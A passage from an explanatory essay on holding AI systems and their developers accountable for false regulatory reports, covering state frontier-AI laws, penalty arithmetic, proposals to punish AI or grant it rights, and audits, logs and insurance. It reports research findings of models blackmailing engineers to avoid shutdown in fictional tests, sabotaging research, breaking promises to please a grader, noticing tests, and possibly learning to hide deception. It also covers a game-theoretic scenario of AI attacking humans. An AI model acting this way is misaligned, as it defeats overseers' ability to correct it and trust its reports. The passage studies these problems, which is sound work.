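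In California, the penalties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect these penalties, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The Illinois penalties mirror New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Someone who knowingly lies can still face charges under general criminal law, though § 1001 normally covers only lies in federal matters.

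The California and Illinois laws make an exception for statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, according to the California State Assembly and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Suppose a large AI developer lets an agent write a safety report that one of these laws requires, and an employee files it unchecked. If the employee honestly believes the report, it was filed in good faith. But a court could find it unreasonable not to have checked it, and the developer would then have to pay even though nobody knew the report was false. Within their narrow field, these laws already close the gap in the brake example.

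The penalties may be too small to make developers check. Suppose that checking a report costs $50,000 and catches every serious error, that 5 percent of unchecked reports contain one, and that the authorities detect a quarter of those. With a penalty of $1 million, not checking costs the developer on average

0.05 × 0.25 × $1 million = $12,500,

so it saves money by not checking. Even at $3 million the expected cost is only $37,500. The penalty would have to exceed $4 million. An earlier version of the Californian bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis, and that would have been enough on these invented figures. Developers may of course check for other reasons, such as their reputation or the safety of their own staff. In Illinois, an independent auditor will also have to review large developers' compliance every year from 2028, which should raise the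 chance of detection.

According to Mayer Brown (2025), California's law also requires a developer to report an incident in which a model uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. A wrong figure in an otherwise routine report would rarely qualify.

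Australia may go further. On 10 November 2026, its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Another is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that does not take reasonable steps to prevent harm its AI model causes, Bot Mutiny reported. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 but has not said what form any new offence would take.

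Britain has had a similar offence for fraud since September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if someone acting on its behalf commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. But prosecutors must still show that a person committed the fraud, so the British offence would not cover the brake report. The Australian proposal would remove that obstacle because it refers to the conduct of the model itself.

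The proposed offence would punish the company. The AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks this is not enough, and told the Guardian that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are almost too rich to fine. The recommendation also covers only companies that develop a model, so it would not apply to the brake maker, which only used one.

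## Whether penalties can deter an AI system, and what could take their place

Australia's proposed offence would punish the developer, but some lawyers have considered punishing the model itself.

A threat deters only if the offender foresees the penalty, has something to lose and would choose differently because of the risk. The usual comparison between the expected penalty and the gain assumes all three. Those assumptions are reasonable for most managers, but they may not be for the AI agent that wrote the false brake report.

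### Foresight and something to lose

An AI agent can foresee a penalty, at least in the sense that current models can read a statute and work out what it forbids. A company can also describe the penalty in the agent's instructions. But the penalty may come too late to matter, because developers usually replace an AI model within a few years. The first Braunschweig verdict came about 19 years after work began on Volkswagen's defeat device.

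It is harder to say what an AI agent could lose. It has no savings or career, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that it lacks a human employee's fear of prison and disgrace. Shutdown is the obvious candidate for a penalty. In fictional test scenarios, models from several developers have blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, which looks like fear of a penalty.

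In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explain the model's behaviour differently. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. An older version, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved much more often when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude. If changing the name alters its behaviour that much, the model probably has no settled aversion to shutdown that a legislator could rely on.

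### Threatening, retraining or withdrawing the agent

The brake company could add a line to the agent's instructions warning that it will delete the agent if another figure turns out to be false. This threat can work only by changing the agent's next decision, because the underlying system stays the same.

The developer could instead retrain the model. In *reinforcement learning*, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers sometimes call a low score a penalty, but it can work even if the model doesn't foresee or dislike it, because training changes the model directly.

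The company could also stop using the agent. This prevents further false reports from that agent whether or not a threat would have deterred it, just as prison stops a fraudster from running a company even if he never feared prison.

Training and threats are not always separate, because a model may learn to act on what it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in two versions of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, saved early and late in its training. Neither version had received safety training.

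The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a programming task that made them choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

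| How often the model broke its promise | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader, and kept its promise less often when the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. If it had put its developer's wishes first, it would have kept its promise more often in that case.

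This is good evidence that incentives can affect what a model does, but weaker evidence that legal penalties would. The developer controls the grader, so a court's fine affects the model only if the developer changes what it rewards. The rates also do not describe the o3 that customers used. Højmark and colleagues expect a model of this kind to behave worse when nobody is grading it or when a wrong answer looks right to the grader. Those are the cases where honesty matters most legally, such as a brake report that the regulator will never recheck.

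Researchers can test deterrence more directly by giving a model the same temptation many times and varying only the stated chance of detection. Studying companies is far harder because it could take a decade to collect enough settlements to detect the effect of a policy change. Højmark and colleagues ran their promise test about 300 times under each condition.

But a model may notice that it is being tested. When the researchers told a newer model, GPT-5.5, that users and the grader wanted different things, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the users. This is one reason they used invented documents instead of instructions. A deterrence test would also need a comparison group that is told lying is wrong but is not threatened with punishment, because any mention of punishment also implies that the conduct is wrong.

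### The case for and against punishing an AI system

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposes three ways to assign guilt when an AI system does something criminal. A person who uses the system as a tool can be guilty, such as a director who tells it to produce a made-up number. A programmer or user can also be guilty if the offence was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. The most controversial proposal is that the system itself can be guilty if it meets every element of the offence. Companies can already be convicted of crimes, and Hallevy sees no substantive legal difference between that and convicting an AI system.

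In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Sarch take this idea seriously but reject it. They begin with an art project called Random Darknet Shopper, a program that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the drugs.

In that case, prosecutors could have looked to the people who supplied the money. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in cases where no person is guilty. They imagine a program that buys course materials for university students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die, even though its makers and the university had taken reasonable care.

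Some advocates of punishing AI systems accept that punishment probably would not deter the program. It could still deter people, because the court-ordered destruction of a valuable system would cost its owner money. Official condemnation might also give victims some satisfaction. However, a fine would also cost the owner money, without a trial of the software, so deterrence adds little to the case for holding the software itself liable.

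Punishing the system would also have drawbacks. Courts would need a test for a guilty mind in software, and legislators would have to make the system a legal person before anyone could charge it. People might then trust such systems more than they should. Abbott and Sarch worry most about *rights creep*, the tendency of legal persons to acquire more rights over time. American companies, for example, have gained wide rights to spend money on political speech.

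They would rely mainly on civil liability, but suggest that legislators who also want a criminal penalty create a *Responsible Person*, who would be criminally liable for failing to carry out duties set by statute. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier by default. In the brake example, it would be the AI developer, even though the brake company chose the task and filed the report. To make the brake company check its reports, legislators would have to put the duty on the user instead.

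### Giving AI systems something to lose

A threat to delete an AI system will have little effect if its owner is likely to delete it anyway. Suppose an agent behaves as if its continued operation were worth 100 units and a successful lie 10. The authorities detect a quarter of lies and delete the agents responsible. If the agent would otherwise keep running, lying costs it

0.25 × 100 = 25 units

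on average, so the threat works. But if there is a 90 percent chance that the owner will soon replace it in any case, the lie puts only the remaining 10 percent at risk:

0.25 × 0.10 × 100 = 2.5 units.

The lie is now worthwhile.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make this argument about future systems that are roughly as capable as people and have goals their owners do not share. Such a system would expect its owner to shut it down or retrain it, so legal penalties would add "no marginal disincentive". They describe the resulting conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. An attack by humans includes shutting the system down or retraining it. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first:

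| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The same is true for humans, so both attack, and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would have had if neither attacked.

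A right not to be shut down may not solve this. The right would make the AI better off at humans' expense, so the AI would have reason to doubt that humans would respect it for long. The right also works only for some payoffs. To make obedience worthwhile, humans must give the AI more than 1,000 of what they would gain by attacking it. But they must also keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Humans can do both if the gain is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999, because giving up 1,000 would leave them with only 2,999.

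Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Trade benefits both sides, and over many years it could be worth more to each than a single successful attack on the other. These rights would also give an AI system something to lose. A court could take money from it in proportion to the seriousness of a breach, or bar it from certain kinds of business, as it might bar a dishonest lawyer.

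Salib and Goldstein therefore disagree with Abbott and Sarch, who say that an AI system's legal personality could consist of obligations alone and fear that rights would follow. Salib and Goldstein think the obligations would be useless without the rights.

The most serious objection to Salib and Goldstein's plan is that an AI system with property could buy weapons, influence or the computing power to improve itself. They would forbid such purchases and require systems to record how they use computing power and disclose information to regulators. They argue that rights increase the danger only if those rights turn a moderately powerful system into one that can defeat humans with little loss to itself. But the result depends on payoffs that nobody can measure.

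Fining AI systems would also run into some of the same problems as fining companies. A system cannot lose more than it owns, so the deterrence trap would apply to it too. A system that can copy itself could leave its money with one copy and lie through another, unless courts treated all the copies as a single offender. The proposal offers the brake company's regulator little help now, because Salib and Goldstein think today's systems are weak enough for humans to control without it.

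### Teaching a model why honesty matters

If threats are unreliable, the developer can try to train a model that behaves well without them. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in fictional scenarios that tempted it to do so.

Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation helped surprisingly little, reducing the average rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

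The researchers achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text by training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. The model trained this way also did better on a broader automated check of its behaviour. That result matters more than the test score, because a model that has practised on scenarios like the test may have learned how to behave only in those scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included some such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

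These results are encouraging, but they come from the model's own developer and concern invented dilemmas, which are easier to recognize than a wrong figure in a long safety report. A regulator should give little weight to a good score on a test that the developer could train for. Training that penalizes only the deception it detects may also teach a model to hide deception rather than avoid it.

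### Designing agents to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making obedience to law a design requirement, especially for AI agents in government and other high-stakes work. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break important laws. The paper contrasts two attitudes to law. The "bad man" described by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes cares only about what the law will do to him, so he lies to the regulator whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart described people who accept a legal rule as a guide to their own conduct. An agent built to behave like them would refuse to lie even if it had no chance of getting caught.

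The law already relies on something similar in human employees. They have no duty to obey an illegal order and are personally liable if they carry it out. A director who wants a false brake report therefore has to find an employee willing to take that risk. He doesn't need a willing employee if he can give the order to an AI agent that always obeys.

Legislators try to build obedience into companies instead of relying only on fines. A company may exist only for lawful purposes, its directors must watch for violations, and a court can dissolve it if it keeps breaking the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would similarly impose legal duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons. In a critical evaluation, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this their central innovation. People would still bear the consequences. For example, a developer might have to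 take reasonable care to make its agents law-following, or a company might be liable for knowingly using one that was not. Regulators could also require proof that an agent is law-following before anyone uses it.

An agent must understand the law to follow it, but this is becoming less of an obstacle. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, and a rule against reporting false test results is simpler than most exam questions. It is harder to prove that an agent will obey when nobody is checking. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test that obviously rewarded honesty would have made it look trustworthy.

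Perfect obedience might also be unwelcome. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automation can strictly enforce rules that legislators never expected anyone to enforce that way. This objection is weaker against a narrow rule that forbids deceiving regulators than against a requirement that agents obey every law. But even a narrow rule would prevent only deliberate lies and illegal orders. If the brake company's agent misread the test records, it would not detect anything to refuse.

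### What could do the work of individual accountability

Prosecuting a person who lied to a regulator can deter others, establish what happened, remove the offender through prison or a ban, and express blame. A government would need to combine several measures to achieve even part of this with an AI system.

| Measure | What it can do | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Find false reports and give the company a reason to check | Removing the system, expressing blame |
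| Preserved logs | Show what people told the agent to do and what it did | Removing the system, expressing blame |
| Incident reporting | Bring known failures to the regulator | Finding failures nobody noticed, removal, blame |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Bring out what employees know | Finding what no employee knows, removal, blame |
| Compulsory insurance | Pay victims, and deter carelessness if premiums reflect it | Establishing the facts, expressing blame |
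| Withdrawal of the model | Remove the system | Establishing the facts, blaming the people responsible |
| Design for obedience to law | Prevent some lies without a threat | Establishing the facts, expressing blame |

**Audits** work particularly well when one system writes many reports. Suppose the agent falsifies 5 percent of its reports at random and an auditor compares 20 of them with the original test records. The chance of finding at least one false report is

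1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

Once an auditor finds a false statement, the company knows which AI agent to suspect and can recheck everything that agent wrote. The risk of discovery also gives managers a reason to check the agent's work first. But an auditor usually cannot stop the company from using the agent, so the regulator needs the power to do that.

Logs of the agent's instructions and actions may be the only evidence of what a director asked for. The agent's written reasoning is less dependable. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on a belief it never states, and that its reasoning often does not match its final action. Investigators may also need to run the agent again, so the company or developer should have to keep a copy of the version that wrote the report. Abbott and Sarch list the need to keep old versions and data among the reasons it can be impractical to explain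 what an AI system did.

**Incident reporting and whistleblower protection** depend on someone noticing the problem. A duty to report within a few days could have led OpenAI to warn about the Medicare breach weeks earlier. An employee exposed Volkswagen's deception, but nobody at the brake company knew that its report was false. As companies use software to read more of their test records, fewer employees will know anything worth reporting.

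Compulsory insurance deters carelessness only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones. Suppose a false report leads to $2 million in claims, and checking its AI agent lowers a company's chance of such a loss from 5 percent a year to 1 percent. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the company's annual premium should then fall from $100,000 to $20,000, and it would spend $50,000 on checking to save $80,000. But if half the companies check and the insurer cannot tell which, it has to charge everyone about $60,000, and checking saves nothing on the premium.

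Participants in the 2025 workshop had reason to doubt that insurers would do much better than this. In cybersecurity, arguably a similar field, insurance does not seem to have led companies to improve their defences, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. Insurers are only beginning to offer policies for AI and may not get the data they need to price them well. Compulsory cover would still ensure that victims get paid when the company cannot afford to compensate them, which is a good reason to require it even if it deters nobody.

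Withdrawing an AI system from use is like banning a manager from office, but regulators would have to decide how widely the withdrawal applies. If only the brake company stops using the model, other companies may still file false reports with it. If the developer has to withdraw it everywhere, thousands of users who did nothing wrong will lose a useful tool. The developer may also replace it with a new model that has the same fault, so the regulator should test the replacement on the task that went wrong. The threat of withdrawal might deter the developer more than a fine, since the developer could lose the income from every customer.

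None of these measures expresses much blame. Deleting a program may satisfy some victims, but others will want to know which people let it file a safety report unchecked. A court can blame the company, or an officer who had the duty and the means to check the report. If everyone involved took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, and victims can expect at most compensation and an accurate account of what went wrong.
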